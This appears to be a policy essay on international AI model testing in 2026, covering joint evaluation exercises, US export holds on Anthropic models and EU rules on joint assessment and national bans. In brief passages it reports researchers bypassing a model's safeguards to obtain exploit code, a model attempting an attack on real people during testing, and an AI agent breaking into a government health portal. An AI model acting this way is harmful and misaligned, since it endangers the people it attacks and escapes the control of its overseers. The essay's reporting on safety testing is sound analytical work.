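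Two automated judges disagreed with human reviewers at average rates of about 23% and 28%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, more often than the judge in the language exercise had. They were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin both were stricter than the human reviewers. Reviewers also disagreed with one another, for instance on whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

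In the cybersecurity strand, the British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two downloadable models on Cybench and on a second set of 79 puzzles called Intercode. Each then changed a few settings to see which affected the results. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect, with both models doing far worse on Cybench than on Intercode. Removing one tool or rewording the instructions had no significant effect. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), produced almost no extra successes.

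Repeated attempts mattered much more. One model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so with 39. A laboratory that gave each model one attempt per task would miss many things that a patient attacker could get the model to do. Five attempts removed most of the uncertainty in the average score, and ten reduced it only slightly further. Faults in the test environment, such as missing files, appeared in 13% to 40% of the failed tasks, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

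Seah and colleagues found that Model E got worse as they raised its temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, while Model F barely changed. The British institute's public summary swaps the two models' results. The mistake is harmless here, but a government that relied on a summary of a joint test could end up adjusting the wrong model.

### Who ran the tests

In a study of African evaluation projects that also covered the Network, Adan and colleagues recorded whether each member led, designed new parts of a test or ran models in the three exercises.

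| Institute | Ran models (out of exercises with a recorded role) | Led | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 2 of 2 | none | 2 |
| Canada | 0 of 2 | none | none |
| EU AI Office | 1 of 2 | none | none |
| France | 1 of 2 | none | 2 |
| Japan | 1 of 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Kenya | 0 of 2 | none | 1 |
| Singapore | 3 of 3 | 3 | 3 |
| South Korea | 1 of 2 | none | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 3 of 3 | 3 | 3 |
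| United States | 1 of 2 | 1 | 1 |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. Kenya's role grew from marking Kiswahili answers in February 2025 to writing ten new fraud tasks in July, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and set the rules for marking them. Canada translated and analysed Cantonese and Farsi and helped with the cybersecurity analysis. Since Canada is rich, poverty can't fully explain this division of work.

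Adan and colleagues also point out that the automated judges in the agent exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Network has no Indian member, and Kenya had no control over the judges. The researchers suggest that the institutes best placed to notice the failures had the least say over the instruments, but add that the records can't show that this caused the failures. The language exercise gives some reason to be cautious about that explanation. The judge in that exercise did worst in Japanese, although Japan had co-led the work and run its own tests, and Kiswahili was not among the six languages with more than 5% disagreement. The judges' difficulty with particular languages and kinds of task probably explains a good part of the pattern.

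Exercise reports have other limits as evidence. The lead institutes organised the work and may have described their own part more fully, and the report on the 2024 pilot names only its three leads. An institute may therefore have run a model even if no report mentions it. Documents also can't show whether Canada or Kenya chose its role, agreed to it as a sensible division of labour, or asked for model access and didn't get it. Adan and colleagues plan interviews to find out.

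As a remedy, they propose that each participant lead at least one family of tasks, receive model access and computing power directly, and keep the right to reuse the tests afterwards. For a jointly owned laboratory, that last right may be the easiest to grant, because copying a test takes little effort. Direct access to an unreleased model is harder to grant because the model could be stolen.

### Free-riding or specialisation

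The institutes have very different resources. The British government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute in 2023, while the US Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year. These sums are not current budgets and cover different things, and the United States can also draw on other agencies for national security tests. According to Adan and colleagues, Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but no documented computers of its own.

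Under Olson and Zeckhauser's account of alliances, the largest member should do most of the work. But the member with the largest economy spent far less on its institute than Britain did, led only one of the three joint exercises and missed the most recent. Singapore, one of the smallest members, led all three. Private benefits explain this pattern better. The exercises ran on Singapore's testing platform, Moonshot, and on Britain's, Inspect, so both governments gained users for their own tools and influence over how others test. Research on NATO similarly found that smaller allies paid more willingly for depots on their own soil.

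Specialisation is one reason institutes test jointly. Singapore could not have judged Kiswahili or Farsi answers by itself, and extra computing would not have replaced the language expertise that Kenya and Canada supplied. Australia ran models in both later exercises. For the language exercise, it borrowed researchers from its national science agency, a university and several private organisations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). An institute with few staff of its own can therefore still make a substantial contribution.

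Some members may still do less because Singapore and Britain do so much. The reports are public, so a government that contributed nothing can read them for free. But the exercises can't show whether Canada, for example, would have run the models if no one else had. Nor can anyone measure a shortfall, because the Network has never set how much each member should contribute.

The results have also been worth relatively little to any single government, so free-riding has been less tempting and has mattered less. The three exercises tested methods, mostly on models that anyone could download, and no release depended on the results. Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise as of October 2026. A laboratory that tested unreleased models would produce findings that governments badly wanted, giving them more reason both to join and to let others pay.

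### Sharing what is sensitive

The institutes share their least dangerous information most freely. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), sets out the Canadian institute's recommendation to be open about methods but withhold details such as datasets on cyberattacks or biological weapons and insights into jailbreaking. Publishing these details would help attackers. It would also spoil the tests, because developers could train models on the questions.

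The withheld material fits most naturally in bilateral agreements, since two governments can check each other's security more easily than ten can. So far, the partnership that Britain and Canada renewed in October 2026 does little more than share information about methods. It provides no joint funding and gives neither government a say over deployment in the other's country. Britain coordinates the Network, but membership did not protect it when the US government asked American developers in September 2026 to hold back their newest models.

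Two declarations from the autumn of 2026 extend to governments outside the Network. The leaders who backed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September wanted evaluation that countries in every region could use. The Network does not provide that yet, since only one of its ten institutes is African and none is Indian. The call adds political support but no testers, because it has no budget or timetable for building more institutes.

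The Paris Declaration of November is more concrete, because its signatories promised a public repository of non-sensitive findings. A country with no institute could at least use it to learn which models others had tested and how. As with the Network's reports, the weakness is that a government can read it without contributing. Companies may also be slow to submit bad results about their own models unless the declaration's common evaluation framework requires it.

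Restricting the repository to non-sensitive findings also removes the details a worried government most needs. The public entry on a new model might record a high cyber risk, which would be enough to justify refusing deployment but would not show an engineer which pumps to repair. The government that ran the test would have those details, and the others would have to ask for them or repeat the test.

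## American holds on frontier models in 2026

A government needs access to a model before it can repeat another country's test of it. In 2026 the US government twice kept frontier models from people or institutions abroad, first by formal order and then by request, and it needed no other country's consent either time.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and block dangerous ones. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that use its models to defend software.

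Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company failed to comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

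The order did not bar Americans from using either model. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a Canadian engineer in Seattle. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

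How narrowly an own-territory veto applies depends on how well the developer can tell users apart. Developers can separate users by country fairly well, though not perfectly. Separating them by citizenship is much harder, so a refusal based on citizenship can easily become a general veto.

The order was so broad because of the law Commerce used. The department can use an "is informed" letter to privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce has often sent such letters to firms that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil also counts as exporting it to that person's country. Commerce applied both to a model that people use over the internet, so answering a foreign customer's question counted as an export.

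Lawyers doubted that the rules apply that broadly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have it. One rule Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for applying it to every foreign person.

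Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers that Commerce might reply that access to a model may slowly give the technology away, because someone who asks the model enough questions can train another model on the answers (distillation). The essay doubts that this argument would succeed, because the export rules do not treat potential access to a technology as a release of it. The rules also exclude compiled software from deemed exports, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

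An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, eleven days after the models were shut off. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). A single department could thus withdraw a product worldwide within hours, while any remedy in court would take much longer.

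On 26 June Lutnick eased the limits on Mythos 5 by dropping the licence requirement for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the requirement for everyone else and for Fable 5, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Approving organisations by name avoided the need to check nationality, but Anthropic described those approved as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

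Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Mythos 5 initially returned only to the approved American organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it to foreign partners in Glasswing.

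### The published evidence

The US government did not publish the order or its reasons. The wording became public when Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June, but the letter did not explain what the danger was.

Most of what outsiders know about the reason for the order comes from Anthropic. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. On the day of the order, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence. After reviewing the Amazon report with the government and Amazon for two weeks, Anthropic announced that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities,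 and that every model it tried could also write the exploit.

The comparison addresses the right question, whether the bypass gave an attacker anything new. But Anthropic chose the models, ran the tests and stood to gain from resuming sales. The administration also objected to the company's conduct, and a senior official blamed its "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

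The US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards from before and after the episode and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's testers thought well of safeguards that its secretary, Lutnick, had found inadequate. Both could be right, because a strong safeguard can still fail in a way that worries a secretary, and Lutnick may have had intelligence that he did not share.

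Anthropic and the government had no common scale for judging how bad a bypass is. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The owners of a joint laboratory could use such a scale to describe a weakness in the same terms, but it would not settle what score justifies refusing deployment.

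The dispute also led Anthropic to train a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Users in every country got the stricter classifier, although only the US government had negotiated with Anthropic.

### How allies reacted

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US government had both helped to red-team Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. This gave Britain no say when allied governments and firms lost access to the models three days after the release. Axios reported that the loss had weakened their cyber capabilities.

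Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI, according to Sobhan. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argued that Washington was worried about cybersecurity at home and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. On this view, the harm to allies was a side effect that nobody in Washington had seriously considered, so protesting about it missed the point.

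Leicht sketches a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia that would build its own frontier model, and concedes that some readers will take the plan as proof that it can't work. He points out that the United States could offer one member large investments or an exemption from export controls in return for leaving, a difficulty that applies equally to a testing laboratory. He wants members to commit most of their resources in advance so that leaving is hard. He also doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join.

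### Voluntary tests and the power to stop a release

The June order came from outside the American system for testing models, which relies on agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs in 2024 and have since renegotiated them. The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover tests before and after release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Avcıoğlu (2026).

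On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary process in which developers would offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The order ruled out turning this into a licensing regime. CAISI can therefore test a model and report its findings but cannot block its release.

In practice, the government could restrict releases without any such power. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, calling the arrangement a short-term step. Its executives pointed out that the promised voluntary framework didn't exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models.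 Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

In July, CNBC's sources said the administration now had to approve which organisations received early access to both companies' most capable models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called participation voluntary. One official said decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*. The framework the White House finalised in August is also voluntary. It covers only closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026).

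Lutnick described the end of the June controls differently, writing that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). That wording describes the role of a licensing authority. The evaluators still had no veto, but the department that employed them had used one, and every developer now knew it could do so again.

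A good test result did not protect the developer either. The two governments, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had red-teamed Fable 5 for thousands of hours, and Commerce still stopped it. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Without one, a government can block a model that tested well or allow one that tested badly.

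### The September request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only and did not give it to Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had never missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials privately saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among American companies. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

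Politico revealed on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back for US review. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day. The timing was awkward for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations promoting the institute as a leader in AI safety.

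The reports don't give the date of the White House's request, so it is unclear from them whether the request was why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Politico wrote that the company appeared to be complying. Anthropic had announced only that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

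The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, and the next day Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that the institute would again be able to test leading models before release. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he had lobbied for the change and gave some of the credit to a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives had talked.

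| Model | Did the British institute test it? |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes, it red-teamed the safeguards before release |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Yes, including cyber tests in July |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes, before public release |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Unconfirmed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Under way in October |

The July tests of Mythos 5 are on record because the model attempted an attack on real people during one of them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later examined the attempt. There is less evidence for the three models in the fifth row, which OpenAI and Anthropic launched on 22 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* connected them with the White House request, but neither company had answered ITPro's questions by publication.

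Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1, the gap was at least 40 days, counting from its launch to the reported reversal.

### Securing American systems first

The administration wanted American systems secured before partners received new models, and there is a reasonable argument for this. A model that finds unknown software flaws is most dangerous before anyone has fixed them, so giving the defenders of American power grids and banks a short head start could be worth some irritation from the British government.

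The official who pointed out that the developers were American companies also described the review as existing US policy for every new frontier model. Yet the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. That is consistent with the policy if American reviewers had already finished with the model, but no public information shows whether they had. In any case, the companies' nationality is a basis for claiming control that would apply equally to a harmless model.

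The British government replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could tackle them alone. An example had emerged the day before Politico's report, when Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A review that secured American systems first would not have protected the Australian portal.

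Britain's better argument may be that its testers help the Americans too. The institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and a flaw in widely used software affects both countries. If the institute has to wait, the early work also falls to an American centre with about an eighth of the institute's annual budget, according to figures in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), although US security agencies can help. The American case therefore supports a brief, predictable delay much better than an open-ended one.

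### What a joint laboratory could count on

The British institute has no legal power to make companies hand over models. It gets access only if the developer agrees and the developer's home government does not object. Britain's agreements with companies and other testing institutes do not bind the US government.

The five owners of a joint laboratory might sign a contract requiring a developer to deliver every new model 30 days before release. An export order like the one in June would make delivery illegal without a licence, and the developer would presumably break the contract rather than the law. After a request like the one in September, delivery would still be legal, but the developer would have to choose whether to disappoint the laboratory or the White House. enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the Politico report, describes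 the companies as facing that choice. Anthropic had particular reason to be careful, because the government had recently shut down its best models and could do so again if it judged the company uncooperative.

The countries that own a facility could ban the sale of untested models. This would let them veto the deployment of an untested model in their own territory, and would give them leverage over a developer that wanted customers there. A ban would have achieved little with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering it outside the United States.

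Making the United States a co-owner would help if American officials then saw the laboratory's tests as their own. It would not remove the problem, since Commerce issued the June order without even consulting other American agencies. An owner can also withhold what it has promised, as Germany did when it withdrew its crews from NATO's jointly owned radar aircraft. Other members can sometimes replace missing crews, but no other country can supply a particular company's unreleased model.

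A laboratory that lost access could still test models that anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that Axios compared in June with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. These tests would be useful because no government can recall those models once they are public. But the laboratory's owners would learn little from them about a more capable closed model before its release.

The October reversal also shows how a home government could divide the owners. Washington restored Britain's access after British lobbying, and reports of the change mention no other country's institute. If one of the five owners could get early access to new models by negotiating alone, it would have less reason to pay for the laboratory or support the others in a dispute.

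On 30 November Burnham opened the British institute's expertise to other countries and asked AI companies to work with it on new standards, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Countries that accept will gain skilled testers, but they will need the same permission as Britain to test unreleased American models.

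## Joint assessment and national refusal in the European Union

The US government held back frontier models in 2026 without asking any other country. European Union law sets out who assesses a risky product for all 27 members and when one of them may refuse it anyway. The EU adopted such rules for genetically modified crops long before the AI Act, and the two regimes treat a dissenting government quite differently.

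### How the EU approves a modified crop

A company that wants farmers to grow its genetically modified seed applies through a national authority, which passes the file to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific agency for food risks. EFSA studies the evidence, most of it from the company, and publishes an advisory opinion on whether the crop could harm people, animals or the environment. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then drafts a decision and puts it to a committee of all the member states.

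The committee needs a qualified majority to approve a draft. Under the EU treaties, that means at least 55% of the states (15 out of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Rejecting a draft takes the same majority, so an abstention makes either result harder. If Germany, France, Austria and Greece all abstained, the other 23 states would represent only about 62% of the population, so they could neither approve the crop nor reject it, even if they all agreed.

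When the committee reaches no majority, an appeal committee of the same states votes under the same rule. If that vote is also inconclusive, the Commission may adopt its draft. The EU designed this as a last resort, but by 2015 the Commission acknowledged that it had become the normal route for genetically modified crops. A government whose voters opposed the crops had little reason to support an approval when it could abstain and let the Commission take the blame.

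The Commission usually approves imports for food and animal feed when member states' votes are inconclusive, but it has been much more reluctant to approve cultivation. The seed company Pioneer applied in 2001 to grow an insect-resistant maize, 1507, in the EU, and EFSA judged in 2005 that it was unlikely to do harm. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to move the application forward. In February 2014, 19 states opposed the maize, five supported it and four abstained. Under the weighted votes then in use, this was not a qualified majority against, so the Commission could have approved the maize, but it did not.

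The owners of an AI laboratory might copy this voting rule so that no single owner could block a decision, as one could under unanimity. They would also have to decide what happens when neither side has enough votes to win. In the EU the Commission then decides, and for crops it has often chosen to do nothing, which has the same effect as a veto.

### Bans that contradicted the assessment

Before 2015 a government that wanted to ban an approved crop had to dispute its safety. The old safeguard clauses, as the Commission official Brégeon describes them in the slides *Directive (EU) 2015/412*, allowed a state to restrict an approved crop only provisionally, and only if it had new information about the risk or a fresh assessment of existing scientific knowledge. A separate treaty procedure required new scientific evidence about the environment.

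Six states (Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) nevertheless banned crops that the EU had approved. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina, which export modified crops, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), where governments settle trade disputes. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had in effect frozen approvals between 1999 and 2003, causing undue delay. It also found that nine bans by the six states broke the WTO's agreement on health measures. That agreement requires governments to base health measures on a risk assessment, but lets them act provisionally when the science is insufficient.

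The EU's own scientific committees had already assessed the crops, and the states' arguments had not changed their view. The panel therefore concluded that there was enough evidence for a proper assessment and that the bans were not based on one. It took no position on whether modified crops are safe. The joint assessment had in effect become the main evidence against the national refusals. An owner of a joint AI laboratory could face the same difficulty, because it would help fund the report that a developer or trading partner then used against its refusal.

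The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion in 2017. Italy had banned MON810, an insect-resistant maize from the American company Monsanto, and prosecuted a farmer, Giorgio Fidenato, who planted it anyway. The court held that a government may take emergency measures against approved genetically modified food or feed only if a serious risk is evident, and that general caution is not enough.

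### Refusing without disputing the science

*Directive (EU) 2015/412* let governments refuse genetically modified crops without raising a safety objection. A state has 45 days after EFSA's opinion to demand that a crop's approval leave out all or part of its territory. It doesn't have to give a reason. The Commission passes the demand to the company, which has 30 days to respond. If the company doesn't respond, farmers in that territory may not grow the crop.

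If the company insists on the full territory, or if the state missed the deadline, the state can pass its own ban, but it must give reasons. The directive lists environmental policy, town planning, land use, social and economic effects, farming policy, keeping modified material out of other products, and public policy, though public policy can't be the only ground. A small island might argue, for example, that it has no room to keep modified and ordinary fields apart. The ban must be proportionate and must not discriminate, and under the directive it can "in no case" conflict with the environmental risk assessment.

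The state sends its draft to the Commission and waits 75 days, during which nobody may plant the crop there. The Commission can comment, but the state may then adopt the draft unchanged.

These refusals cover cultivation only. A state that opts out must still let approved seed and harvests circulate, and it can't stop farmers in other countries from growing the crop. Since April 2017, a state where a modified crop is grown has had to prevent contamination into neighbouring states that ban it, unless geography makes this unnecessary. A state that has opted out can later allow cultivation again without the company's consent.

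The Latvian minister who chaired the Council, where national ministers vote, promised "freedom of choice" (Council of the EU, 2015). Governments used the new right quickly. The directive opened a six-month window for crops already approved or awaiting approval, and by the time it closed in October 2015, 17 states had opted out for their whole territory. Belgium had opted out for Wallonia, and Britain, then a member, for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Monsanto did not object for MON810 within the 30 days allowed, so the governments never had to defend their reasons. The company had few customers in those countries, so accepting the opt-outs was presumably cheaper than contesting them.

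According to the directive's preamble, the opt-out was also expected to improve the approval process, but it did not. In January and March 2017, the states voted on approving 1507 and a second maize, Bt11, and on renewing the approval of MON810, but reached no qualified majority for or against any of them. In the decade after the directive, the Commission approved no new modified crop for cultivation. MON810 remained the only modified crop that farmers grew, mainly in Spain.

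A government that opted out kept its vote in the committee, which probably explains part of this. It could keep the maize out of its own fields and still vote against letting Spanish farmers plant it. Some governments may also have wanted to avoid being seen by voters to support modified crops, whether or not the crops were grown at home. In 2017 the Commission proposed ignoring abstentions in the appeal committee, which would have produced clearer results, but the proposal stalled in the Council.

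The Commission had also tried in 2015 to extend the opt-out to imported food and feed, but the European Parliament rejected this by 577 votes to 75. Many members doubted that a state could keep modified feed out without border checks inside the single market. A national refusal to allow planting is much easier to enforce than a refusal to allow imports, because a field stays in one place.

### Testing and restricting AI models

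The AI Act distinguishes between models and systems. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and a system is a product built on one, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through its AI Office. National market surveillance authorities, which also deal with unsafe products such as dangerous toys, supervise many systems.

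The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether the developer has met its obligations, when documents alone don't settle the matter, or to investigate systemic risks in the most capable models. The Office must first consult the AI Board, where each member state has a representative, but the Board can't block the evaluation.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the computers that run it, and the same access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the testers did, which matters because a developer that knew the tests could train a model to pass them.

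The Commission may use outside experts for the testing. It can choose them from its scientific panel, from a standing list or through public procurement, and must review their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. This review could be a problem for the consulting firms in the consortium that builds the AI Office's cyber tests, if they also work for AI companies.

Unlike Britain's AI Security Institute, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a fine does not guarantee access to the model, and an American export order like that of June 2026 could still stop the developer from providing it.

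After an evaluation, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce a risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "where necessary and appropriate". The article uses the word "request", but a developer that ignores one can be fined.

The article allows measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It sets no such condition for withdrawal, the strongest measure, but EU courts would probably still demand good evidence because they require measures to be proportionate. In urgent cases, the July 2026 rules let the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if the developer appears to have broken the Act.

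A separate body, the scientific panel, can prompt an investigation. It has 60 independent experts, with no more than three from any one country, who serve in a personal capacity for two years at a time, according to the European Commission. The Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to send the AI Office a reasoned "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The Commission may then use its powers after informing the Board, but neither the panel nor a government can order a test.

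These powers have applied only since 2 August 2026, and the Commission adopted the detailed rules for evaluations less than two weeks earlier, so they have almost no track record. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which people lost control of models. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions no alert. This is weak evidence that the panel hasn't issued one, because alerts go to the AI Office and the article doesn't require anyone to publish them.

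The member states voted on the July rules in a committee that uses the same qualified majority as the crop committee, and it gave a favourable opinion. The states vote on each crop product, but for AI models they vote on the general rules and leave decisions on each model to the Commission. This removes the deadlock, but it also means a government cannot vote against a particular model.

### When one country bans an AI system

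National authorities have a stronger role over AI systems. Under *Article 79*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an authority that suspects a system of endangering health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates whether it complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority must restrict or ban the system on its national market and notify the Commission and the other states. Article 80 lets an authority check systems that their makers have classed as not high-risk.

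The other national authorities then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified, and the other authorities must take suitable restrictive measures too. If an authority objects, or the Commission thinks the ban breaks EU law, the procedure in Article 81 begins. The Commission consults the state and the company and decides within six months of the notification, or within 60 days for a prohibited practice. If it upholds the ban, the other states must also restrict the system. Otherwise, the state that imposed the ban must withdraw it (Article 81(2)).

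A national ban under these articles therefore either spreads to the whole EU or ends. One country can't keep it permanently, as it can a ban on growing genetically modified maize. The ban stands while the procedure runs, though, and a developer might replace the system in those six months, before the Commission has ruled on it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, did not change these articles but reduced what they cover. The AI Office now has sole charge of most systems whose maker also built the underlying model, which should include the chatbots that the leading developers sell under their own names. It also took charge of systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. A national authority with good reason to suspect that the company behind such a system broke the Act can ask the AI Office to intervene. The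 AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Before restricting a system on a national market, the AI Office must notify that country's authority but doesn't need its agreement.

Suppose the state worried about its water supply is in the EU. If an engineering firm sells software that controls pumps for safety, the national authority remains responsible, even when the software uses the firm's own model, because the amendment leaves critical infrastructure to national authorities. If the state fears that criminals could use a developer's chatbot to attack those pumps, the authority can only send a request to the AI Office.

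The amendments also delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems in regulated products. A recital reproduced by Springlex says the national safeguard procedure covers high-risk systems that present a risk, prohibited systems, and systems that break the transparency rules and present a risk. Until the high-risk rules apply, national authorities will mostly have to rely on the prohibitions and the transparency rules. Another prohibition, on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

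Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company runs them, and leaves states responsible for their own national security. Each government can therefore refuse a system for its armed forces without justifying the decision to EU institutions, and the Commission can't stop a government from using one that its neighbours consider dangerous. If a product also has civilian uses, the Act still applies to those uses. It is much less clear whether a government could invoke national security to keep a product off its whole civilian market.

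### Who pays

The EU budget pays for EFSA and the AI Office, so every member state contributes roughly in line with its national income. A state that refuses to allow a crop gets no refund for the assessment. The applicant pays for its own studies. States where farmers grow the crop must take precautions at the border, so part of the cost of one country's refusal falls on neighbours that accepted the crop.

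The amended AI Act requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the yearly budget negotiations. Companies bear some of the cost directly. If a high-risk system under the AI Office's supervision needs an independent check before sale, the provider pays the testing body. The AI Office may also recover its enforcement costs from a company that broke the rules. Fines go into the general EU budget, not to the AI Office.

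Member states may have to pay a fee when they consult the scientific panel. The 2026 amendments set the fee at the rate the Commission pays the experts. A small state might pay for advice on a suspicious system and share a finding that helps all 27, which gives the others a reason to free-ride.

The Act also provides for common testing capacity. The European Commission's *Article 84* requires the Commission to designate at least one "Union AI testing support structure". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 152* gives the purpose as reinforcing the member states' capacities. National authorities will be able to have a system tested without owning a laboratory. An older EU law on product safety allows the EU budget to fund such facilities, but the Commission chooses them and no state holds a share in them.

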